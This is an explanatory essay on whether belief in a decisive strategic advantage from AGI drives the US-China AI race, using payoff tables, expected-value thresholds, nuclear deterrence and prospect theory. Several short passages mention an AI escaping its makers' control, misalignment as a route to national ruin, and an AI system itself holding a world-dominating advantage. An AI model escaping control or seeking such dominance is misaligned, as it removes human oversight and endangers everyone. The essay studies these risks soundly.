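# Why the belief in decisive advantage drives states and firms into an AI race

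## What an AI race is and what it means to enter one

An AI race is a competition between states, or between companies, to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most or all of the human cognitive work that matters economically or militarily. Many people who write about the race expect AGI to be followed by superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Some also expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. Nobody knows whether AGI would give anyone such a lead, but according to one explanation of the race, governments and companies enter because they believe it could, even when they think it unlikely.

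The two states at the centre are the United States and China. In the United States, companies do most of the work, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, with Microsoft and Amazon also paying for the data centres. The best known Chinese company is DeepSeek. According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, its cheap and capable model of January 2025 upset the assumption in Washington that America had a comfortable lead. American politicians talk openly of a race. It is much less clear whether the Chinese government is racing, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that it is.

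As of December 2026, whether AGI has already arrived depends partly on what the word means. The term has drifted from its technical origins, as Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September, its president Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then welcomed reporters to the AGI era, as Siegler (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI was here. Around the same time, according to the business newsletter The Hornet, OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. The company also rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it can find unknown flaws and break into well-protected systems unaided. AI coding agents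 now do a crucial share of the engineering behind new AI. Chinese models trail the American ones by a varying margin. No state or company dominates the world, so if AGI is here, it did not immediately bring the dominance that people hoped for or feared.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) observes that the target of the race need not be AGI. It could be any AI powerful enough to give a decisive advantage, and if AGI turns out not to provide one, the competitors can race for superintelligence instead.

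### Race, entry, speed and caution

A race is a contest to reach a goal that the participants believe rewards whoever gets there first. Competition without such a goal is not a race. Countries compete over economic growth, for example, but as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark, there is no GDP race, because no level of GDP ends the contest. The EA Forum entry *AI race* describes a stronger reward, where the first team to develop the technology takes all or most of its benefits.

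Some analysts deny that AI competition looks like this. A commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, rejects the idea of a clear end point and expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely behind any American breakthrough. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes a marathon in which the country that best spreads AI through its economy comes out ahead. Both may be right, but the definition depends on what the participants believe, so two governments that wrongly imagine a finish line are still racing towards it. Karl Mueller, an analyst at RAND, suggests in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first, then copying what they did and putting it to better use. A country with that strategy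 could spend enormous sums on AI without being in a race for AGI, because it does not think the advantage lies in being first.

Entering a race means deciding to join it or to stay in it. An entrant also chooses how fast to go and how much care to take, and writers often treat all three choices as one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for instance, define racing as letting the aim of reaching AGI before others drive most of what one does in AI development, and they include a willingness to give up some safety. That is a fair description of an all-out race, but it is a demanding standard. They concluded in 2025 that no AGI race was under way, because governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many companies published their models' weights.

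In practice, deciding to enter an AI race is separate from deciding how cautious to be. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, told TIME that he saw no contradiction between AI safety and vigorous efforts to win, and wanted America to pursue both. Others in Washington, he said, thought safety had no place in a race. They disagreed with him about caution but agreed that America should compete. Similarly, a company persuaded to test its models for another three months is still in the race, and can be as committed to it as a faster competitor.

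### Expected value and equilibrium

Two ideas from the theory of choice do most of the work in arguments about entry.

Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. Suppose a company thinks there is a one in fifty chance that the race has a prize, worth 1,000. If the prize exists, entering would raise the company's chance of winning it from zero to one half. The expected value of entering, before costs, is then 1/50 × 1/2 × 1,000, which is 10. If entry costs 6, entering is worthwhile by this measure, even though the company is 98 per cent sure that there is no prize.

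That calculation treats the rival as part of the scenery. An equilibrium takes the rival's choice into account: it is a set of choices from which no party can do better by changing its own choice alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing, which they go on to attack, with these payoffs (A's comes first in each pair):

| | B stays out | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays out** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
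| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B stays out, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by abstaining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by abstaining. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the only equilibrium is for both to race, and each gets 2 when each could have had 3 if both had abstained.

The two philosophers then change the numbers. Racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, they argue, so they lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. A lead may also be hard to turn into domination, so they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. Now A gains nothing by racing against a B that stays out, and both staying out becomes an equilibrium too. It is a fragile one. On these numbers racing never leaves A worse off than abstaining, and it protects A if B does race, so an A with the slightest doubt about B would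 still go in. (The authors ask readers to attend to the order of the payoffs and not to their size, but the tie is a matter of order.)

Nobody has measured the value of reaching AGI alone, so the payoffs in the game represent what each side believes it would gain. If a government changes its mind about those gains, the game changes too, even if the technology stays the same.

### Three readings of the claim

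The claim is that belief in decisive advantage brings states and firms into the race, whether or not the advantage is real. Mueller's chapter comes closest to stating it. He argues that how quickly the world approaches AGI, and what would follow from reaching it, matter less than what decision-makers believe about them. He is writing about whether states will attack each other's AI programmes, so applying his point to why they enter the race extends his argument. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, do discuss the race itself, and describe an all-out race as "driven by expectations" of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage.

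Sentences like these can mean three things.

The claim that belief in decisive advantage drives the AI race can be read as a truism, since every choice depends on beliefs. Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a state unaware that superintelligence might bring decisive military advantage would have no motive to race for it. Read this way, the claim explains nothing about AI in particular, and no observation could count against it.

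On one reading, states and firms enter an AI race even when they think success is far from certain. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) expect that once officials think a massive engineering effort could get their own country to AGI, they will reason that the other side can do the same, and may start at once while still unsure that the science is ready. This reading could be false, since a government might well ask for proof before it spends a fortune.

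An actor would count against the long-odds reading if it thought the prize possible and huge, could afford to compete, and thought that competing would make a difference, but still stayed out until the evidence was strong. In 2020 Levin and Maas could find no laboratory with even a multibillion-dollar annual budget and no sign of a government crash programme, although scholars had been writing about AGI and world dominance for years. Their explanation is that the people with the money did not think more money would yet buy AGI. If they are right, this case looks like restraint at long odds but does not count against the reading, because those people did not think that competing would make a difference yet.

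The Trump administration is hard to classify. Dean Ball, who worked on its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told TIME that most people in the administration thought an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) overblown and unlikely, yet the administration was determined to beat China. It could have been pursuing a decisive advantage that it thought unlikely. It could equally have been engaged in ordinary rivalry over markets and weapons, which does not depend on a decisive advantage. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said publicly that China might reap the economic and military benefits, which is consistent with ordinary rivalry. To support the first reading, officials would have to cite the small chance of a decisive advantage as their reason, or do things that ordinary gains could not justify. But stated reasons are poor evidence. Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), thinks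 that states talk publicly of economic and scientific leadership while their security officials privately fear a rival's insurmountable advantage. He may be right, but he does not document the claim.

On the loose-belief reading, actors would enter an AI race even if decisive advantage were impossible, because their beliefs are only loosely tied to the facts. This is a much stronger claim, since it requires that a belief can arise without any basis and then survive contrary evidence long enough to cost real money. There are partial precedents, including a 1980s programme in which, by Levin and Maas's account, the Pentagon's research agency misjudged how close AGI was. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) predicts that rivals will act on rumours if they merely think an adversary is months from AGI, though this has not yet been observed.

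Beliefs that follow the evidence would count against the loose-belief reading. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not undo nuclear deterrence. He reasons that no state could trust an untested, AI-designed first strike to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, so no lead in AI would let it safely invade one. Suppose he is right. If officials come to accept his argument and scale back their efforts, then belief drives entry but follows the evidence, and the loose-belief reading fails. If they never accept it and keep racing, that reading gains support. If they accept it and race just as hard, then belief in decisive advantage was not what moved them, which counts against every version of the claim except the truism.

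### The beliefs that matter

"Belief in decisive advantage" is shorthand for several beliefs, and an actor can hold some without the others. Four of them affect the decision to enter a race: that a decisive advantage can be won, that AGI is near, that a rival is racing, and that one's own entry changes who wins.

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas became popular together in Washington policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would seize lasting dominance. None of these ideas implies another. AGI could be two years away, for example, and give its builder only a good business. But people who adopt the ideas together may treat evidence for one as evidence for all three.

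There is some evidence that believing the prize exists affects what people want to do. RAND ran a series of exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that those who saw AGI as granting a first-mover advantage argued for a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual processes. They all faced the same scenario, so the difference lay in the participants. The evidence is still weak, because advice in an exercise has no real consequences and people who like aggressive responses may be readier to believe in first-mover advantages. The wargame that TIME watched in Paris is weaker evidence. Both teams raced, but its designers had written powerful and dangerous AI into the rules.

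States and firms have little reason to race unless they believe AGI is near, since a prize fifty years off is no reason to hurry. Levin and Maas suggest that states keep asking themselves whether they could sprint to AGI from here, given any amount of money. While the answer is no, states give up little by cooperating. Once it becomes yes, their incentives can shift suddenly. Outsiders might notice the change if, for example, a laboratory suddenly seeks vastly more funding or a government turns nationalistic about AI research. Levin and Maas estimated that a sprint on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost something like $80 billion a year, and thought private funders effectively couldn't afford it. They were wrong about private funders, as by 2025 five American companies were together putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres. The spending shows that these companies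 expected a great deal from AI, but data centres also earn money from customers, so it doesn't by itself show that anyone expected to dominate the world.

The belief *that a rival is racing* determines which column of the payoff table A thinks it is in, and it can be false. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) already distinguished the rhetoric of a race from real shifts in strategy, and Rendall and colleagues find that in public China neither talks nor behaves as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. This is also the only one of the four beliefs that can make itself true. If the United States races because it thinks China is racing, China gains a reason to race that it may not have had before.

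*The case for racing also assumes that one's own entry changes who wins.* The expected-value calculation doesn't work without this assumption, but it isn't among the four that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list. (Their list does include the assumption that a nation's security depends on who gets the advantage, which concerns how bad losing would be.) A small country may be convinced that AGI is close, that the winner will dominate the world and that two giants are racing for it, and still sensibly stay out because nothing it could build would alter the result. In the earlier example, a company faces one chance in fifty that a prize worth 1,000 exists. If entering raises its chance of winning that prize by one percentage point instead of fifty, entry is worth 0.2 instead of 10, and at a cost of 6 the company should stay out.

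## Decisive strategic advantage and whether AGI could give it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Under his definition, which Mateusz quotes in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, the holder has technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The holder could be a state, a company or an AI system acting for itself. Bostrom asked whether the holder could then form a singleton, his word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

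The bar for a decisive strategic advantage is high and changes over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

Lesser advantages are common. Azerbaijan gained a first-mover advantage by adopting military drones early, and James Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, thinks this helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. The gain was limited to one disputed region. Even much greater military superiority may not be decisive. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea and a vastly larger economy, yet it has not been able to make the Kim regime stop developing nuclear weapons.

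A company that dominated the market for AI would still be subject to a government. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought such a firm was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to get away with seizing everyone else's. He also argued that if AI made a project with a billion-dollar budget 1,000 times as productive, the project would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and that at 10,000 times it would have only a modest share of world output.

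People who want America to race rarely use Bostrom's term. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats these phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's, which is probably a mistake, since a country could have robust military superiority and still be unable to dictate how a nuclear-armed rival governs itself.

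### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until the Soviet Union developed its own bomb in 1949, the United States was the only nuclear power. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes those years as an opportunity to create a singleton, and says that Americans seriously discussed options such as building up the arsenal and then threatening to use it. Pimpale writes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that senior officers called for a preventive war, but that the idea never got further than a strategy exercise. The United States did not come to dominate the world while it held the monopoly.

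It is hard to say whether America could have done so. One member of Katja Grace's reading group argued that if the Americans had bombed Soviet cities in the first year and quickly replaced their few bombs, they could have gone on to rule the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its army and territory and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few more cities would not have crippled it, he thought, and might have prompted Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. The second argument looks stronger for the early years, when bombs were scarce and aircraft had to carry them past Soviet air defences.

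American leaders may also have been unwilling to launch a surprise nuclear attack. They did not think the public would tolerate one, and they did not want to start another war, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview recorded in November 2025. Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, balked at the number of deaths. "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets," he said.

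Bostrom distinguishes having a decisive advantage from being willing to use it, so on his definition the monopoly might have been decisive but gone unused. Pimpale thinks an advantage its holder would never use hardly counts. He redefines the term as the ability, together with the plausible political will, to stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than one's own while continuing to develop it oneself. By that test the monopoly was not decisive. Pimpale's definition is the better guide to what a leading power will do, but it is less useful to a rival, who has to decide whether to race before knowing what the leader is willing to do.

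### What would have to be true

For AGI to give a state or company decisive advantage, five conditions would have to hold. First, its lead would have to be large. Second, the lead would have to last long enough to be turned into power. Third, the holder would have to be able to stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. Fourth, it would have to be willing to use its advantage and able to bear the consequences. Fifth, the AI would have to stay under its control. The US nuclear monopoly easily met the fifth condition, because a bomb has no aims of its own, but it failed the fourth because the US was not willing to use it, and it may also have failed an earlier one.

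The argument that one group could gain a large lead begins with the intelligence explosion, an idea that the statistician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney argues that a small lead could grow rapidly once one group automates its research, and that both chip production and algorithms have many orders of magnitude of improvement left. If two laboratories are six months apart and automation makes the leader's research ten times as fast, then by the time the follower automates its own, the leader will have made as much progress as five years would have brought at the old pace.

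That example favors the leader, because it assumes the follower gets no help from its own, slightly weaker AI in the meantime. KatjaGrace made the related point in 2014 that until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

Much therefore depends on how quickly AI goes from human level to far beyond it. Pimpale recalls that early theorists thought this might take hours or weeks, because they did not imagine systems that needed lengthy training. Language models do need it, so he expects the change to take months or years, with several projects accelerating together and none very far ahead. Rivals who copy the leader would shorten the lead further. A 2026 Cipher Brief opinion article, *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, puts the American lead over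 China in frontier models at two to three months, down from more than a year.

Those who expect decisive advantage reply that a lead in AI would spread to everything else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers whether a century's progress could happen in a decade, with a technology explosion followed by an industrial one, in which machines build the factories that make more machines. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* acknowledges that superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" able to override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. Aschenbrenner was more definite, writing in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that whoever led on superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage.

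The favourite precedent is the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and Incas, in which a few hundred men brought down each empire of millions. When members of KatjaGrace's reading group discussed it, several objected that the Spaniards were helped accidentally by smallpox and had far more than a few hundred men, since large numbers of local rebels joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find human allies too. He has a point, but the conquest is still a poor guide to a contest between the United States and China, because each of them could destroy the other's cities, while the Aztecs had no way to attack Spain.

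### Turning a lead into power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, addresses the second condition. Stokes supposes that AGI exists or is imminent, without judging whether it will arrive, and asks how the United States or China would gain or lose power. He concludes that neither would become dominant automatically. The state with AGI would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could perform more cheaply than the alternatives, and then turn the results into wealth and influence. He thinks this could sometimes prove unworkable.

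He proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could shift the balance:

1. faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
2. more influence over the world's information
3. new military capabilities
4. large-scale misalignment or loss of control of the AI
5. political effects further downstream

The list includes ways to lose power as well as gain it. An AI that escapes control could ruin the country that built it, and Stokes wants the United States to prepare programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society and protect social cohesion. He also advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China builds it first, which makes sense only if China's lead would leave enough time to do so.

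Wars give further reasons to expect a slow conversion. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that intelligence has limits against an opponent who is trying hard to be unpredictable. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 is the standard example of one great power outwitting another, but it was a gamble. If the French and British had seen through the plan sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. An AGI might pick the best gamble available, but it could still fail. Speed has limits too. Drones changed the war in Ukraine, and both armies responded with jamming and nets. Weisiger thinks any system that gave one side a large advantage would become the other side's main target, so even a military with AGI could fight only as fast as it could replace its losses.

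Fearon adds that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm has to be manufactured and then adopted by an army, which takes thousands of small decisions, many of them disputed. He suspects that the greatest military gains will go to whichever country best reorganises its defence industry, which depends more on its government and society than on AGI. This objection is weaker if AI can do the organising, as it presumably could if it can do most cognitive work. But people would still have conflicting interests, and physical construction would still take time.

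### Whether a rival could still retaliate

Much of the argument depends on nuclear weapons. An article in Lawfare calls nuclear deterrence, rather than AGI, the most important element of the AGI race. Deterrence relies on second-strike capability, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with a devastating one. Winter-Levy's colleague Nikita Lalwani told Rodriguez that an attacker could defeat it by destroying all the rival's weapons at once (a "splendid first strike"), by disabling the networks that carry the order to fire, or by shooting down whatever the rival launched.

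*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike would be worth the risk:

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

Here V* is the smallest prize that would justify striking, π is the probability that the strike disarms the rival, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the attacker's outlay. If D is 1,000 and I is 1, a strike that works half the time needs a prize worth more than 1,000. At 95 per cent reliability the prize need only be about 54, and at 99 per cent about 11. So if AI could make a disarming strike reliable, much smaller prizes would tempt an attacker. The paper argues that no such calculation restrains anyone in an AGI race, because whoever first gets an AGI that obeys them dominates everyone else in every domain and leaves them unable to retaliate.

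Fearon argues that nobody could trust an untested strike, even with AGI, because thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right together. An AI can learn to run an air traffic system because the system operates every day and its mistakes are visible. A strike would happen only once, so an AI would have no comparable data, and Fearon does not see how it could reliably estimate the chance of success.

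The defender can also hide its weapons by keeping submarines at sea, bombers in the air, launchers on the road and spare warheads deep underground. A colleague of Fearon's suggests that if AI made the oceans transparent, the nuclear powers could move their submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Decoys are cheap, and a defender can keep adding them until the attacker's search becomes unmanageable. The RAND analyst Edward Geist, whom Fearon cites, thinks that combining all the sensor data may be beyond any computer, even a quantum one. States already protect their nuclear systems from cyberattack by keeping them partly air-gapped (physically cut off from outside networks), and they could do so more strictly. A cyberattack that disabled communications would work only for a time, so the attacker would still need to find and destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

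Fearon also does not expect a perfect missile defence. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a bomb can be delivered without a missile. He points out that smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, so a threatened state might smuggle in small nuclear devices and leave them in place.

He concedes that he has no answer if an AI could brainwash a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among their five worst problems. He also accepts that AGI might make a first strike against today's forces more likely to succeed, and that the scramble to restore deterrence could itself be dangerous. But he objects to arguments that assume AGI can do anything physics permits. He says that anyone who believed them would have no reason to race either, because no one could trust even their own government with such powers.

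AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* replies that meeting the requirements for a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive at the necessary scale, and that a great lead in AI might make it affordable. The strike need not be perfect either, if missile defences can stop the missiles that survive it. This is a fair answer to the points about decoys and concealment, but a weaker one to the point about testing, because even a rich attacker cannot rehearse the strike. The margin for error is also very thin, since one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

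*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* offers a better reply, arguing that although nuclear weapons would give a threatened state time, it could not adapt fast enough without comparable AI. Earlier weapons arrived slowly. If the United States had fielded a modern intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine in service, both sides would have been strongly tempted to strike first. Winter-Levy agrees that the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than states can respond. Some improvements would also be hard to see. A rival would notice an ocean full of new sensors, but might miss that the United States had become much better at reading the satellite pictures it already had.

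Most of Fearon's countermeasures take time to build, so his case is strongest where AI advances over years and rivals know roughly what is coming. His critics' argument requires faster change that extends to submarines and missile defences as well as software. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that the mere impression that an adversary can find a state's weapons might be enough to undermine deterrence.

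### Whether the holder could use it and keep control

A country able to disarm another would still have to decide to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on an AI system's prediction that the plan would work. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept such a prediction on trust. Even a successful attack might not make the other country obey. The United States had overwhelming technological superiority over the Taliban but fought them for two decades without getting its way. Mateusz gives the example of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, whose few dozen or few hundred people have Stone Age technology and have driven off everyone who has tried to make contact. Outsiders could plainly destroy the islanders but have found no acceptable way to make them do anything, although they have also had little reason to try.

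Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes a country almost certain to get what it wants, from an "overwhelming" one, which also lets the country get it while losing almost nothing itself. If China kept a few working missiles, America might have a decisive advantage but not an overwhelming one, and might then prefer to leave China alone.

Secrecy can make an advantage harder to use. Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that a state can reveal, and so use as threats, from those that work only while they are secret. A government that had found a way into its rival's command network could not say so, because the rival would then block the access. The government could benefit only by attacking, so it would face the same reluctance that held American leaders back after 1945.

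The United States can hope to gain from a superintelligence only if it keeps control of it, but China has reason to fear an American superintelligence either way. If the system escaped its makers' control, the United States would not have gained a decisive advantage and might no longer have a government. Delaney points out that this would be no better for China than an American victory.

### How far informed opinion ranges

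Published probabilities are rare. Delaney thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. By disempowerment he means that the Communist Party would fall or that China would cease to be a great power. This is one analyst's judgement, and it concerns superintelligence rather than AGI. It is also an estimate of what China will believe, which he thinks is closely related to the truth but not identical to it.

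The five conditions help to explain why experts disagree so widely about the chance of decisive advantage. Someone who gives each condition an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance of decisive advantage at about 33 per cent. At 95 per cent for each condition, the chance is about 77 per cent, and at 50 per cent it is about 3 per cent.

Writers disagree widely about whether AGI would give a decisive advantage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* treats absolute domination as a settled outcome, and Aschenbrenner comes close to that view. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), thinks superintelligence would transform the whole strategic landscape but is not certain to arrive. Weisiger expects real military benefits but a comparatively small reward for being first. The Cipher Brief article denies that crossing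 any threshold in AI would give a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one. The sceptics tend to study war and diplomacy, while several of the believers come from AI, and each group may be underrating the difficulties the other knows best.

Even sceptics such as Fearon do not rule out a decisive wonder weapon. Fearon says that one is "not likely enough to warrant intensive arms racing", which leaves open how likely it would have to be to justify racing.

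## The case for entering when the chance of decisive advantage is small

How likely a decisive advantage would have to be before racing made sense depends on what an actor could gain or lose, and on how much its own effort would change. A government that risks little by competing can reasonably act on a much smaller chance than one that risks a great deal. The argument for entering at long odds has five premises:

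1. There is some chance, p, that whoever wins the race gains a decisive advantage.
2. Entering raises an actor's own chance of winning by d, and lowers its rival's chance by the same amount.
3. If the advantage is real, winning is worth W and a rival's victory costs L.
4. Entering costs c whatever happens, and adds r to the chance of a disaster that would cost K.
5. An actor should enter if the expected gain exceeds the expected cost.

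Suppose a government has a chance q of winning if it stays out. If the prize is real, staying out is worth qW − (1 − q)L to that government, and entering is worth (q + d)W − (1 − q − d)L before costs. The difference between the two is d(W + L). W and L add together because every point of probability that moves from the rival to the government brings a chance of victory and removes a chance of defeat. The prize is real only with probability p, so the government should enter if

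$$p \times d \times (W + L) > c + r \times K$$

A state that placed no value on winning, so that W was zero, could still have reason to enter the race if it dreaded losing.

### A worked example

With W + L set to 100, every other quantity is a percentage of the gap between winning and losing. Entering raises the government's chance of winning by 30 percentage points (d = 0.3) and costs 0.5. If the gap were worth ten years of American output, very roughly $300 trillion, that cost would be about $1.5 trillion.

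With no risk of disaster, the left side of the condition is p × 30 and the right side is 0.5. The government should enter if p is above 0.5/30, or about 1.7 per cent, so a belief of 2 per cent is enough.

Now suppose that entering also adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that brings a loss of 100, equal to the gap between winning and losing. The right side becomes 1.5 and the threshold rises to 5 per cent, so the same government, with its 2 per cent belief, should stay out.

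The threshold is sensitive to both numbers:

| Rise in own chance of winning | No added disaster risk | 1 point of added risk | 5 points of added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **30 points** | 1.7% | 5% | 18% |
| **10 points** | 5% | 15% | 55% |
| **1 point** | 50% | never | never |

"Never" means that even certainty about the prize would not justify entry. A small chance of decisive advantage can justify racing for an actor that could plausibly win and thinks racing is fairly safe.

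The example treats p and r as separate, but they may move together. Someone who gives decisive advantage a 2 per cent chance presumably doubts that AI will become very powerful, and an AI too weak to give decisive advantage may also be too weak to cause a disaster. If only an AI that could give decisive advantage could cause the disaster, entry would have to lead to disaster in half the cases where such an AI was possible to add one percentage point of risk. So someone who doubts that decisive advantage is possible can't simply adopt a believer's estimate of the danger. Some disasters, though, could happen even if decisive advantage were impossible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war, which a state might start merely because it believed that its rival was about to win.

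The risk of a disaster that would ruin everyone may not deter players from entering the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two players who each decide when to deploy AGI. If it goes wrong, both suffer equally, whoever deployed it. The cost of ruin is therefore the same whether a player moves first or second, so it cancels out when the player compares the two. This is the case where r is zero in the entry condition. If the rival is going to build AGI just as dangerously anyway, K drops out however large it is. As a result, there are situations in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The paper calls this set of situations the "suicide region" and finds that it grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

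The result depends on the assumption that the rival will accelerate whatever the actor does. The paper contrasts its model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the players have not yet started racing. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI would exceed the first mover's gain. An actor who would start the race should therefore expect to add much more risk than one who joins late. Even the latecomer's r is unlikely to be exactly zero, since the leader may speed up when it sees another competitor behind it.

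### Why people may act on even smaller chances

Decision-makers don't necessarily multiply stakes by probabilities. In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people tend to give small probabilities more weight than an expected-value calculation would, a tendency that lotteries and insurance companies profit from. In one of their experiments, 72 per cent of respondents preferred a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 5,000 to a certain gain of 5, although the two have the same expected value. When the question was about losses, 83 per cent preferred a certain loss of 5 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000.

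In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to people's choices. By that formula, a typical person treats a 2 per cent chance of a gain roughly as if it were 8 per cent, and a 1 per cent chance of a loss as if it were 4 per cent. Put 8 per cent into the worked example and the left side comes to 2.4, which is more than 1.5, so the government that should have stayed out now enters. But it may overweight the disaster too. If it treats the added 1 per cent risk as 4 per cent, the right side rises to about 4.5 and it stays out again. (Strictly, the theory applies weights to the chances of final outcomes and not to p by itself, so this is only a rough guide.)

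Overweighting favours entry only when the prize, or the rival's victory, is more vivid to the decision-maker than the disaster. That may well be the usual case in a defence ministry, where people spend their careers thinking about rivals. Kahneman and Tversky also noticed that people sometimes ignore very unlikely events altogether. In later experiments, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) found that people who learn the odds from repeated experience, rather than from a description, tend to give rare events too little weight. Nobody has repeated experience of AGI, but plenty of officials have seen technologies fall short of their promoters' claims, and they might dismiss a 2 per cent chance without much thought.

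People can also overweight a small chance deliberately. The journalist Ron Suskind describes in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) how Dick Cheney, then the American vice-president, reacted in November 2001 to intelligence that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. If there was a 1 per cent chance that they were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, Cheney said, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". He understood that the chance might be small, but proposed that beyond a certain level of danger the response should not depend on the odds.

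Applied to the race, the doctrine treats p as 1 once it reaches 1 per cent. In the worked example, the left side rises from 0.3 to 30, so the government should enter even if doing so adds 29 percentage points to the chance of disaster. Some of the doctrine's appeal is reasonable, since a 1 per cent chance of losing a city justifies a great deal of effort by ordinary expected value. But if racing brings a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the doctrine requires the government to treat that catastrophe as certain too, and so to stay out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued similarly in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) that precautions against one disaster can create the risk of another. In practice, a government following the doctrine acts on whichever danger someone raises first, and in national security that is usually an enemy.

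### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers have a different worry about acting on small chances. Eliezer Yudkowsky described it in 2007 as Pascal's mugging, and Nick Bostrom presented it as a short dialogue in the journal *Analysis* in 2009. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a vast reward. Pascal thinks this almost impossible, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until its value multiplied by the tiny probability is more than the wallet is worth. If Pascal maximises expected value, he has to hand over the wallet, which is absurd.

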